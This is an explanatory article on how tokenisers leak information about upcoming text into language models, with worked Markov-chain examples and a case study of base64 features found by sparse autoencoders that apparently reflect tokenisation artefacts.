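# How tokenisation leaks information about upcoming text and creates misleading features in language models

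## How text becomes tokens, and how researchers read a model's features

Language models read and predict text in tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens before the model receives it. In a string of random characters, the earlier characters give no information about the next one. A model that reads the string as tokens may still have some information about the next character, because the tokeniser used that character to determine where the current token ends. A *tokeniser leak* is information about upcoming text that the tokens so far carry but the characters so far do not. A researcher who finds this information inside a model can easily mistake it for foresight, or for knowledge of what the text is about.

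### Cutting text into tokens

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Jiang and Gong (2026) call it the de facto standard in *Incremental BPE Tokenization* and name GPT-5 and Qwen-3 among the models that use it.

Developers build a BPE tokeniser once, from a large sample of text. A program splits the sample into single characters (or bytes, in most recent models), counts how often each pair of adjacent symbols occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Each round adds one entry to the vocabulary and one rule, called a merge, to an ordered list.

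Suppose the first two merges are t+h and th+e. To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "the" starts as `t`, `h`, `e`. The merge t+h turns this into `th`, `e`, and th+e then gives `the`, a single token. The word "that" starts as `t`, `h`, `a`, `t` and becomes `th`, `a`, `t`. The merging stops there because no `e` follows `th`, so th+e doesn't apply.

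Jiang and Gong write the procedure as a chain of operations. Let φ₀ be the string s as single characters, and let T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ be the merges in order of priority, each of which replaces every matching pair from left to right. Then

T(s) = Tₘ(… T₂(T₁(φ₀)) …).

Each merge is applied to the whole stretch of text before the next one begins, so the common tokenisers wait for a complete stretch before they output anything. Where a token ends can therefore depend on later characters. In the toy example, a lone `th` means that the next character cannot be "e". The next section gives the general proof.

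WordPiece, the tokeniser of Google's BERT model, uses longest-match encoding instead. In *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) describe how the program finds the longest vocabulary entry that fits the start of the remaining text, cuts it off, and repeats until it has used up the word. The name "johanson" may become `johan`, `##son`, where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Such a tokeniser may have to look several characters ahead. In one of the paper's examples, the vocabulary contains `a`, `abcdx`, `##b`, `##c`, `##cdy` and `##dz`, and the word is "abcdz". The entry `abcdx` matches as far as the "d" but fails at the "z", so the longest entry that fits is `a`, and the result is `a`, `##b`, `##c`, `##dz`. If the word had ended in "x", it would have been one token, so the length of the first token depends on a character four places after the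 "a".

BPE does not always pick the longest piece. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give the example of "Thing", which the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-2 encodes as `T`, `hing` although its vocabulary also contains `Th`. The merge that makes `hing` comes earlier in the list than the one that makes `Th` (the tokens' vocabulary numbers are 722 and 817), so the "h" is already part of `hing` when BPE reaches the merge of `T` and `h`. Researchers therefore have to work out what a particular token boundary reveals separately for each tokeniser.

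Before BPE or longest-match encoding starts, most tokenisers split the text into coarse pieces, a step called *pre-tokenisation*. Later merging cannot cross the boundaries between these pieces. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) gives the example of "I'm fine.", which becomes `I`, `'m`, `fine` and the full stop. The tokeniser usually makes this split with a regular expression, a formal pattern for matching text. It takes the longest stretch from the start of the text that fits the pattern, sets this aside, and repeats the process on the rest.

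The splitting pattern affects which tokens can form. GPT-2's pattern keeps a single space attached to the word after it, so " cat" can be one token. Meta's Llama 3.1 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes `100`, `000`, `0` (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). Other tokenisers group from the right, the way people write thousands. Some designs relax the first split. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokeniser that can join complete pre-tokens into larger units. Its tokens hold about 20 per cent more bytes on average than those of ordinary BPE.

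A vocabulary usually offers many ways to spell the same text. With the toy merges, "the" could be `the`, or `th`, `e`, or `t`, `h`, `e`, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the text. The tokeniser is deterministic and outputs only one of them, the *standard tokenisation*, which most of the literature calls "canonical". Since developers run all training text through the tokeniser, the training data contains `the` and never `th`, `e`. Vieira and colleagues point out that a bigger corpus would not change this. Models still give non-standard sequences a little probability, because the last step of their computation assigns every token a value above zero. Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of possible encodings for "Hello, world", and the standard one is the most probable.

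Models cope surprisingly well with other ways of cutting the same text into tokens. Zheng and colleagues re-encoded the prompts of 20 benchmarks without changing the characters. With randomly chosen finer cuts, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4 per cent of its usual performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7 per cent and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1 per cent. With one token per character, the figures fell to 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 per cent. Models without instruction tuning did far worse. They sometimes seemed to understand the prompt but continued it in misspelt words such as "haviin", and Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models treat unusual cuts as spelling mistakes. If they are right, the models respond to where the cuts fall as well as to the letters in the text.

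### What a hidden state can contain

A language model of the GPT kind turns the tokens so far into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts its weights so that the token which in fact comes next receives a high probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps,

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

with one more factor for the event that the text ends there.

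Nearly all language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and then add to that vector at every layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of component that do this. Attention modules bring in information from other positions, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position in one layer is called a *hidden state*.

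A mask stops attention in GPT-style models from reaching forward, so the hidden state at the fifth token depends only on tokens one to five. (BERT and other masked language models have no such restriction and need separate treatment.) Even so, a hidden state can hold information about later text that the model did not predict from the content of the earlier text, because the program that splits text into tokens has access to the later characters when it produces the earlier tokens. This could not happen if the model took characters as input.

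### Probes, sparse autoencoders and logit weights

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs sentences through the model and saves the hidden state at each word with a label such as noun or verb. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest.

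Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low depends on what it is compared with. Probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe may memorise its training labels. One remedy, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that score from the original. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. This control would probably miss a tokeniser leak, because the leak is real information in the input and the probe can use it without memorising anything. A network with random weights is a more useful comparison here, because it receives the same tokens and may pass the leak on.

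Probes find only what a researcher thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels: it is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large set. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such networks at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. The neurons themselves were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The autoencoder approximates the MLP's activation vector x as

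x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is active. Each direction, with its activation, is a *feature*. (Researchers also use the word for directions that they find by other means.) Training on 8 billion activation vectors minimised the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. The run that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

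One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent at high activations. Tokenisation affects even this clear case, because the tokeniser often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, one for each byte, and the feature typically fires only on the second.

To see what a feature does, Bricken and colleagues examined its effect on the model's output. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on these scores is close to linear, so multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights gives a number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the feature's *logit weights*, which measure how much it raises or lowers each token's score.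 Most of the Arabic feature's logit weights are near zero. The few strongly positive ones belong to Arabic characters and to bytes that begin such characters.

The autoencoder's training did not use the feature's effects on the model's output, so the agreement between where the feature fires and which tokens it promotes is independent evidence that the model uses the feature. Logit weights can exaggerate a feature's role, for instance when other features have already made the same tokens extremely unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore also removed the feature from the activations and ran the rest of the model. In the examples they show, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse.

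### What makes a feature spurious

A feature can pass all these checks and still be *spurious*. In the context of tokeniser leaks, this means the feature exists and may well affect the model's output, but the researcher's description of it is wrong.

Suppose a model with the toy tokeniser has a feature that fires on `th` and lowers the score of every token that begins with "e". The model has learned that its tokeniser never produces a separate `th` token before an "e". But an English reader would expect "e" after "th" more than any other letter, so a researcher might conclude that the model has inferred that the word will be "that" or "this" and not "the". The logit weights look the same under both explanations, and removing the feature would damage the same predictions. Bricken and colleagues found a real case of this kind among features for base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

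To test whether features reflect the model or only the data, they also shuffled the transformer's weights at random and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the new features fired on a single token, and they found no interpretation of the others that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the data. A tokeniser leak doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the regularity comes from the tokeniser but the model has learned it and acts on it.

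Researchers can also correctly identify the information a probe finds but wrongly assume that the model uses it. Belinkov reports experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the property from the hidden states. Researchers can check for this mistake by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction. If the output stays the same, they have no evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

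Interventions are much less useful for detecting a wrong description of a feature. Barez and colleagues make a related point about steering, in which researchers add a vector to the hidden states to shift a model's behaviour. They write that successful steering shows that the vector has a causal influence but does not by itself explain the mechanism. To test the description of the imaginary `th` feature, a researcher would have to keep the letters the same and change where the tokeniser splits them.

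## Why the end of a token says something about the next character

In the toy tokeniser, a standalone `th` token means that the next character is not "e". Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* that effects of this kind occur with both longest-match encoding and BPE, and that more training does not remove them. Their simplest example uses only two letters.

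### A text made of two letters

Suppose a text consists of the letters A and B, and the probability of each letter depends only on the letter before it (a first-order Markov chain). After an A, the next letter is B with probability α and A with probability 1 − α. After a B, it is A with probability β and B with probability 1 − β. The vocabulary contains `AA`, `A` and `B`, and the tokeniser always takes the longest entry that fits. It splits "AABABAAAB" into `AA`, `B`, `A`, `B`, `AA`, `A`, `B`.

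The token `A` occurs twice in this sequence, and a `B` follows it each time. The tokeniser would have included a second A in the same token, so a reader who sees the token `A` knows that the next letter is B, unless the text ends there. From the letters alone, the reader would know only that the last one was an A, and would expect a B with probability α.

The tokens form a Markov chain too, with these probabilities for the next token:

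| Last token | next is `AA` | next is `A` | next is `B` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AA` | (1 − α)² | (1 − α)α | α |
| `A` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `B` | β(1 − α) | βα | 1 − β |

In the first row, the next letter is an A if the next token is `AA` or `A`. These two entries add up to 1 − α, the same as for the letters. In the last row they add up to β, again the same as for the letters. Only the row for the lone `A` differs. To derive it, let γ be the probability that a text begins with the letter A. The first token is `A` only if the text begins with "AB", which has probability γα. The first two tokens of these same texts are `A`, `B`, so that pair also has probability γα. The probability that `B` follows `A` is therefore γα/γα = 1.

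Phan and colleagues call the mismatch *next-character sampling bias*. Take a prompt with the characters x₁…xₙ, which the tokeniser turns into the tokens t₁…tᵢ. The prompt has the bias if

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ) ≠ P(xₙ₊₁ | t₁…tᵢ),

where the right-hand side adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the character xₙ₊₁. For the prompt "A" and the next letter B, the left-hand side is α and the right-hand side is 1.

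### Why more training data does not help

The two sides differ however large the corpus is, because the right-hand side already describes a perfect model of the tokenised text. In the training data, `B` follows a lone `A` every time, so a model that learned the data perfectly would give `B` a probability of 1. More data brings a real model closer to 1 and further from α.

Phan and colleagues state the general result in terms of *invalid encodings*, their name for non-standard tokenisations. A token sequence is invalid if converting it to characters and tokenising them again gives a different sequence. For example, `A`, `A` is invalid because it spells "AA", which the tokeniser turns into the single token `AA`.

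They prove that no tokenised text begins with an invalid sequence. Such a sequence has probability zero, and the probability of whatever comes after it is undefined. If a sequence is valid but one more token would make it invalid, that token has probability zero. For longest-match encoding, they add that a continuation has probability zero if its characters would change the tokens so far. The proof relies on the tokeniser making the same choices for part of a text as for the whole. For example, if some text began with the tokens `A`, `A`, the tokeniser would also produce `A`, `A` from the string "AA" alone, which it doesn't.

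The prediction after an invalid sequence is undefined for a perfect model of the data. Real networks still produce an output there, and the benchmark results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that it is often sensible. Real networks also don't give impossible tokens a probability of exactly zero, but training favours getting close to zero. Suppose a model gives the permitted next tokens a total probability of Z and the impossible ones the rest. Phan and colleagues show that setting the impossible tokens to zero and scaling up the permitted ones to sum to one lowers the model's expected loss at that point by −log Z. For example, a model that put half its probability on `AA` and `A` after a lone `A` would incur one extra bit of loss each time.

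To see what a trained network does, they generated text from a third-order chain with random probabilities, in which each letter depends on the previous three. The vocabulary had eight tokens: `A`, `B`, `AA`, `BA`, `BBA`, `BAAB`, `BBAA` and `BBBA`. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture and six hidden layers on the tokenised text. For each combination of three final letters, they averaged the model's predictions over 100 runs with contexts of different lengths.

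Adding up the probabilities of the tokens that begin with each letter gave results far from the true probabilities, including zero for some letters that the chain does produce. A correction based on the tokeniser's rules recovered the true probabilities from the same model. The model had therefore learned the statistics of the letters, and the errors came from conditioning on tokens.

The effect is especially strong in this vocabulary, where a lone `B` can only be followed by "BBB", again unless the text ends first. If "A", "BA" or "BBA" followed the B, the tokeniser would have used `BA`, `BBA`, `BBBA` or something longer.

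The follow-up by Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, found the same bias in a third-order chain with BPE. In another of its experiments, the text came from the two-letter chain with α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, so an A follows an A with probability 0.6. During training, the tokeniser had `AA` in its vocabulary half the time and only the single letters the other half.

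After the tokens `B`, `A`, the trained model gave a probability of 0.43 that the next letter was A. After `B`, `A`, `A`, which only the single-letter tokeniser can produce, the probability was 0.59, almost the true value. After `B`, `AA`, `A`, it was about 0.0001. The model had used the earlier tokens to identify the tokeniser, and it adjusted its prediction after the final `A` to match.

An ideal reader would also give 0.43, as a short calculation (not in the paper) shows. After a `B`, a lone `A` has probability 0.3 with the single-letter tokeniser and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 with the other. Seeing a lone `A` therefore makes the single-letter tokeniser 2.5 times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of 5/7, and 5/7 × 0.6 is 0.43. So varying the tokeniser weakened the leak but did not remove it.

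### How much a boundary is worth

The size of the leak is easy to work out for fair coin flips. The figures below follow from the table above with α = β = ½ and are not from Phan and colleagues.

With a fair coin, earlier letters carry no information about later ones, so the text-only baseline for the next letter is 50 per cent. After `AA` or `B`, the next token is `AA` with probability ¼, `A` with probability ¼ and `B` with probability ½. After `A`, it is always `B`. Let a be the share of lone `A` tokens in a long text. A quarter of all the other tokens have an `A` after them, and no `A` follows another, so a = (1 − a)/4, which gives a = 1/5. The best possible reader of tokens is right every time after a lone `A` and half the time after the other tokens:

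1/5 × 100% + 4/5 × 50% = 60%.

A poorly chosen baseline can hide this advantage. Someone who looks only at token ends and answers "B" every time also scores 60 per cent, because token ends are not a random sample of positions. A boundary after an odd number of A's exists only where a B follows. The remaining uncertainty about the next letter averages 0.8 bits for the reader of tokens, compared with 0.97 bits for someone who knows only that 60 per cent of the answers are B, and 1 bit for the text-only reader.

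Tokenisation does not make the text as a whole any easier to predict. A model that reads letters gives a text beginning "AB" probability ½ × ½ = ¼. A model that reads tokens gives it the same probability, ¼ × 1, because the token `A` is less likely than the letter A but is always followed by `B`. In the follow-up, Phan and colleagues prove in general that the two kinds of model give every complete text the same probability. When a token model generates text, choosing `A` means that the next letter must be B, but when it reads text that someone else has written, the tokeniser has already used the next letter to choose the token.

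The general measure of a leak is the mutual information between the boundary and the characters that follow, given the characters so far. Let x be the characters so far and F the characters still to come. Let E be 1 if a token ends after the last character of x, and 0 if it does not. Then

leak = I(E; F | x) = H(E | x) − H(E | x, F),

where H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The last term is zero, because anyone who has the whole text can run the tokeniser and see whether a token ends there. So the leak equals the uncertainty about the boundary for someone who knows only the characters so far. If q is the probability of a token end,

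leak = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

At the start of a coin-flip text that begins with A, q is ½ and the boundary leaks exactly one bit, the most the formula allows. The leak is one bit whenever the current run of A's has odd length so far and zero everywhere else, so it averages a third of a bit per letter.

The measure uses only the latest boundary. A model also receives the earlier ones, but they add no information. Jiang and Gong prove for BPE that if one cuts a standard token sequence after any token, the tokens before the cut are still the standard tokenisation of their own text. Phan and colleagues prove the same for longest-match encoding. One can therefore reconstruct every earlier boundary from the characters so far and the fact that a token ends here.

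A single token boundary can reveal more than one bit if it was unlikely. Seeing a token end rules out every continuation that would have prevented it. If the token end had probability q, the probability of each remaining continuation is multiplied by 1/q, and the reader gains −log₂ q bits. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) lists possible GPT-2 token sequences for a text beginning "Hello, worl". The three most likely have a combined probability of 99.98 per cent, and in all of them the letters "worl" belong to a longer token such as ` world`. A token end after the "l" would therefore have a probability of at most 0.02 per cent and reveal more than 12 bits. But such a boundary is so rare in ordinary text that the average leak at this point is below 0.003 bits.

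### Under byte-pair encoding, the order of the merges matters

In the two-letter chain, the boundary rules out a character, but with BPE it sometimes rules out only a token. For example, suppose the toy tokeniser has an added merge, so that its list is t+h, e+r, th+e, in that order. The word "then" starts as `t`, `h`, `e`, `n`. The first merge makes `th`, the second doesn't apply because there is no "er", and the third makes `the`, leaving `the`, `n`. In "there", the second merge joins the first "e" to the "r" before th+e can apply, leaving `th`, `er`, `e`.

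With this tokeniser, the token `e` never follows `th`. The letter "e" can follow, but only if an "r" comes next, so a lone `th` excludes "then", "them" and "these" but leaves "there" possible. If th+e came before e+r in the list, the vocabulary would be the same, but the tokeniser would cut "there" into `the`, `r`, `e`, and a lone `th` would rule out the letter "e" altogether. When Phan and colleagues restate their proposition for BPE, they keep the parts about tokens and leave out the part about characters.

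In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo2-1B the prompt "Hello wor", which becomes `Hello`, ` wor`. The tokeniser always makes ` world` a single token, so it never puts `ld` after ` wor`. The model gave `ld` a probability of about 0.0005, whereas with only "Hello" as the prompt, it gave ` world` a probability of 0.03. The most likely token after ` wor` was `l`, with a probability of 0.2, so the model had almost excluded the token `ld` but not the letter "l".

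For BPE, the list of excluded tokens depends only on the last token. Hayase and colleagues give a proof, which they credit to van Antwerpen and Neubeck, that a BPE sequence is valid exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is valid. One can check a pair from the merge list alone, by seeing whether a merge crosses the boundary between the two tokens, so a researcher can work out in advance which tokens can never follow ` wor`. How much this exclusion reveals still depends on the context. Ruling out `ld` reveals more after "Hello wor" than in most other places, because `ld` would otherwise be a far better guess there.

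Longest-match encoding does not have this property. With the vocabulary `a`, `b`, `c` and `abc`, the pairs `a`, `b` and `b`, `c` are both valid, but the sequence `a`, `b`, `c` is not, because the tokeniser turns "abc" into one token. This cannot happen with BPE, because it can only build `abc` by first making `ab` or `bc`.

### When nothing leaks, and how far a leak can reach

There is no leak if the token boundary stays in place whatever text follows. Phan and colleagues show that longest-match encoding guarantees this when the last token is not part of any longer token in the vocabulary. In their two-letter example, `AA` and `B` meet this condition and `A` does not. With the vocabulary `AAA`, `AA`, `CB`, `A`, `B`, `C`, only `AAA` and `CB` meet it. Later letters cannot extend such a token, so the prediction is the same whether it is based on the letters or the tokens.

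The condition is not enough for BPE, where a later letter can also break up a token. Suppose the merges are b+c and then a+b. The string "ab" becomes `ab`, which is not part of any longer token. But in "abc" the first merge joins "b" to "c", which gives `a`, `bc`. A token `ab` therefore means that the next letter is not "c". Meta's Llama 2 tokeniser behaves similarly: "hello" is one token, but "hellow" becomes `h`, `ellow`. Phan and colleagues say that with BPE it is generally hard to identify the places without a leak, although pre-tokenisation helps.

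The two methods also differ in how far ahead the text can affect a boundary. A longest-match tokeniser never has to look further than its longest vocabulary entry, so if that entry has M characters, text more than M characters past a boundary cannot affect it. The lone `B` in the third-order experiment comes close to this limit, because the boundary reveals three letters and the longest tokens have four.

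In BPE, a token can depend on letters further ahead, because one new letter may set off a series of merges that runs back through the text. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, construct an example that can be extended to any length. With three rules, the merges are c+d, b+cd and a+bcd, in that order. The string "abc" stays as three tokens, since none of the merges applies. When a "d" follows, the first merge makes `cd`, the second `bcd` and the third `abcd`, leaving a single token. So if the first token is `a`, the next three letters cannot be "bcd".

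Berglund and van der Merwe also prove that one never has to look ahead by more characters than the number of merges multiplied by the length of the longest token. For GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257, this limit would be about half a million characters even if no token were longer than ten. They call the bound "clearly quite loose" for most realistic vocabularies, because it assumes that every merge interferes with the next one on the list.

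Jiang and Gong narrow the range for a particular text by finding the longest stretch at the end of the text so far that could begin a vocabulary entry. No future token can start before that stretch, and their program outputs earlier tokens as soon as they are the same in every tokenisation still possible. Measurements by Hayase and colleagues suggest that little uncertainty usually remains. A model had to process 24.24 tokens on average to cover every tokenisation still possible at the end of a text, compared with 23.51 for the standard tokenisation alone.

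Pre-tokenisation limits the leak more firmly. Merges cannot cross the edge of a pre-token, so in "the cat" the letters of "cat" have no effect on how BPE cuts "the". Most tokenisers split English at spaces and punctuation, so a leak usually ends with the current word. But Hayase and colleagues note that the position of an edge can depend on later text. For example, if a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the right, the position of the first edge in a long number depends on how many digits the number has.

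The limit is also weaker where the pieces are long. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and neither does program code with the unnecessary spaces removed. Jiang and Gong report that the usual splitting patterns produce longer pieces in Chinese than in English, and that CodeLlama, Meta's model for program code, applies BPE without splitting the text by such a pattern. In these cases a boundary may depend on characters well beyond the current word.

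## The base64 features that turned out to follow the tokeniser

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues found what was probably a tokeniser leak in a small language model. They wanted to know why one of the sparse autoencoders they trained on the model learned a single feature for base64 text, while a larger one learned three.

Base64 represents binary data with 64 characters: the 52 capital and small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". An encoder takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character for each group. The three letters of "cat" become "Y2F0". Programs use base64 to put images, encryption keys and other files inside text. If the data are random, every character is equally likely at every position, so the text-only baseline for the probability that the next character is a digit is 10/64, or 15.6 per cent, whatever came before it.

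### One feature becomes three

The model was the one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons described above, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Bricken and colleagues call it model A. Model B has the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Their autoencoder A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096 and A/2 has 16,384. A/1/2357 means feature 2357 of autoencoder A/1.

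A/0 has one base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. In A/1, three features together seem to cover the same tokens, and A/2 has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting* and found it in many other contexts, including Arabic script and mathematical prose. They conjecture that the model has clusters of similar features, which point in nearby directions because they have similar effects on the output. A larger autoencoder can separate the members of a cluster that a small one has to cover with a single feature.

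Feature splitting also explained why small autoencoders have many features that fire on just one token and on every occurrence of it, such as the ` P` in ` P`, `attern`. These features were puzzling because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow ` P` without using its MLP. In larger autoencoders, the ` P` feature split into many features, which fire on ` P` in different contexts and promote different continuations. A separate ` P` token may also leak information about the upcoming text, since it rules out words that the tokeniser would have started with a longer token, but the paper does not discuss this.

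The three base64 features in A/1 all promote typical fragments such as `zf`, `mF` and `Gp`. They differ in where they fire:

- A/1/2357, the letter feature, fires mostly on letters.
- A/1/2364, the digit feature, fires mostly on digits.
- A/1/1544 fires on some base64 strings and not on others, at first sight without any rule.

Bricken and colleagues studied the letter feature in the most detail. To check that it responds to base64, they gave each string s the score

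log (P(s | base64) / P(s)),

where the upper probability treats s as random base64 characters and the lower one comes from the overall frequencies of its tokens. The feature proved quite specific to base64, but its activity had a correlation of only 0.38 with the score. They blame this mostly on the score, which is also high for hexadecimal strings, and the model has a separate feature for those. The letter feature also had gaps inside base64 strings. In one set of examples it stayed silent on the single digits 2, 4, 7 and 9, where the digit feature takes over.

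This split does not prove that the model treats letters and digits differently. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that autoencoders sometimes split one binary attribute into ten or more features. Each feature fired on a small subset of the examples with the same value of the attribute, and the subsets had no clear meaning. Autoencoders trained with other random seeds or other data found similar features more often than chance would predict, so chance in training doesn't fully explain the splits. In a toy model with only two real clusters, a randomly initialised autoencoder with enough features achieved a lower loss than an ideal one with exactly two. Some splits therefore come from the autoencoder's training objective, so we have to look at what the features do.

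### The digits missing from the predictions

Bricken and colleagues next compared the logit weights of the letter feature and the digit feature, shifting each set to a median of zero to make them comparable. The two features promote largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much lower weights to digits. After a token made of digits, the model predicts more base64, but not another digit.

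They wrote that this was "likely an artifact of tokenization". Their example is the string "Bq89mp". The tokeniser would never split it into `Bq`, `8`, `9`, `mp`, because it would join the two digits to give `Bq`, `89`, `mp`. If the current token is a single digit, the next token is therefore unlikely to be a digit, even in a random string.

This is the same effect as in the two-letter chain, where a lone `A` meant that a B came next. If a lone digit ruled out all ten digits as the next character, 54 of the 64 possibilities would remain. A reader of random base64 would gain log₂ 64 − log₂ 54, or about 0.25 bits, out of the 6 bits that each character carries. The saving is small, but it is available at every lone digit in every base64 string, so training rewards a model that learns it. (This calculation and the ones below are not in the paper.)

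The rule is strict only for single-digit tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found that some tokenisers split numbers using BPE without any special rule for digits. GPT-3's tokeniser, for instance, may have a token for 710 but not for 711. If such a tokeniser merges 1+1 before 7+1, it splits "711" into `7` and `11`, so a digit follows a lone `7`.

Bricken and colleagues say only that their one-layer model's tokeniser used BPE. Singh and Strouse concluded from the irregular vocabulary of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 that it used BPE without a digit rule, but they did not study the one-layer model. If that model's tokeniser worked the same way, a lone digit would rule out all ten single-digit tokens as the next token, but only some of the longer number tokens.

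In random base64, a single-digit token would rarely be followed by another digit, assuming that letters and digits never share a token and that every two-digit number has its own token. Under those assumptions, it can happen only in a run of at least three digits. The chance that a digit is followed by two more is (10/64)², or 2.4 per cent, and the chance that it is followed by a non-digit is 84.4 per cent. The character after a single-digit token is therefore a digit at most about 3 per cent of the time, whereas a reader who saw only the text would expect a digit 15.6 per cent of the time. If the explanation is right, the digit feature should suppress single-digit tokens more than it suppresses longer numbers.

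Letter tokens probably leak information too, but they make a digit more likely to come next. The character after the token `Bq` cannot be a letter that the tokeniser would have joined to it. If that ruled out half of the letters, the probability of a digit would rise from 15.6 to 26.3 per cent. The gap between the two features' weights for digits may therefore combine a drop after digits with a rise after letters, both caused by the tokeniser.

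A competing explanation does not involve tokens. The ASCII codes for English letters, digits and common punctuation marks all begin with a zero bit. When base64 encodes such text, the first character of every group of four is a capital letter or one of "a" to "f", never a digit. The last character of a group can be a digit, as in "Y2F0" for "cat", and the next character is then always a letter. A model that read single characters could learn this too. But Bricken and colleagues found that none of the strings on which the digit feature fires most strongly decode to ASCII text, which counts against this explanation, at least for those strings.

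They report no test on base64 made from random bytes, and no experiment that changes the token boundaries while keeping the characters the same. Their evidence for the leak is the logit weights and the known behaviour of BPE, which is probably why they wrote "likely".

### The feature that looked like an error

The remaining feature, A/1/1544, looked more like a fault in the autoencoder than the digit feature did, because it fired on some base64 strings but not on others that seemed just as random. The clue was its particularly strong response to the token `ICAgICAg`, which is the base64 encoding of six spaces in a row. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings on which each of the three features fires most strongly. Only those for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to ASCII text.

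Base64 is decoded in groups of four characters, so an excerpt that starts in the middle of a group decodes to nonsense even when the source was plain English. For the comparison, the researchers therefore used the substring of each excerpt that decoded to the most printable characters.

ASCII text leaves traces in the base64 characters. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero bit, but a random byte does so only half the time, so the chance that four base64 characters from random data could encode three ASCII characters is 1/8. For five such groups in a row, the chance is 1/32,768. A reader who knew where the groups start could therefore recognise encoded text from a short stretch, and even sooner if it contained repeated pieces such as `ICAg`. These clues don't depend on where the tokens end, although it helps the model that `ICAgICAg` is a single token.

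The firing patterns of both features were misleading. The digit feature fires on a simple rule, but its distinctive effect on the output probably comes from the tokeniser. A/1/1544 seemed to fire at random but tracks a property of the encoded data.

### Is the digit feature real?

Someone who looked only at where the features fire would probably have described A/1/2364 as "digits in base64 strings". That description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model separates digits from letters. A researcher might wrongly suppose that the model recognises numbers inside encoded data, or that base64 has a rule about where digits can go. The logit weights would seem to support the second explanation, because the model predicts that digits rarely follow digits. In random base64, however, a digit is as likely to appear after another digit as after any other character.

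The automated checks in the paper would not have prevented this mistake. In one, Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature fires. Simple token features do very well on this test. The median score was higher for the model with shuffled weights, which has many single-token features, than for the trained model. In another check, Claude judged whether a token was likely to follow when the feature fired. Half the tokens were among those the feature promotes most, and half were random. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time on average for features and 58 per cent for single neurons. This check did not specifically test the tokens that a feature suppresses. A description such as "digits in base64, followed by more base64" could score well on both checks and still miss the only important difference between the digit feature and the letter feature.

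The digit feature is still real in the sense that it helps predict the model's behaviour. It marks a consistent direction in the activations, and its logit weights fit the statistics of the tokenised training data. If the tokeniser explanation is right, the model has learned to use information that tokenisation leaks about upcoming text, and this feature is an example. Bricken and colleagues avoided publishing a misreading of the feature because they looked at its logit weights and thought of the tokeniser.

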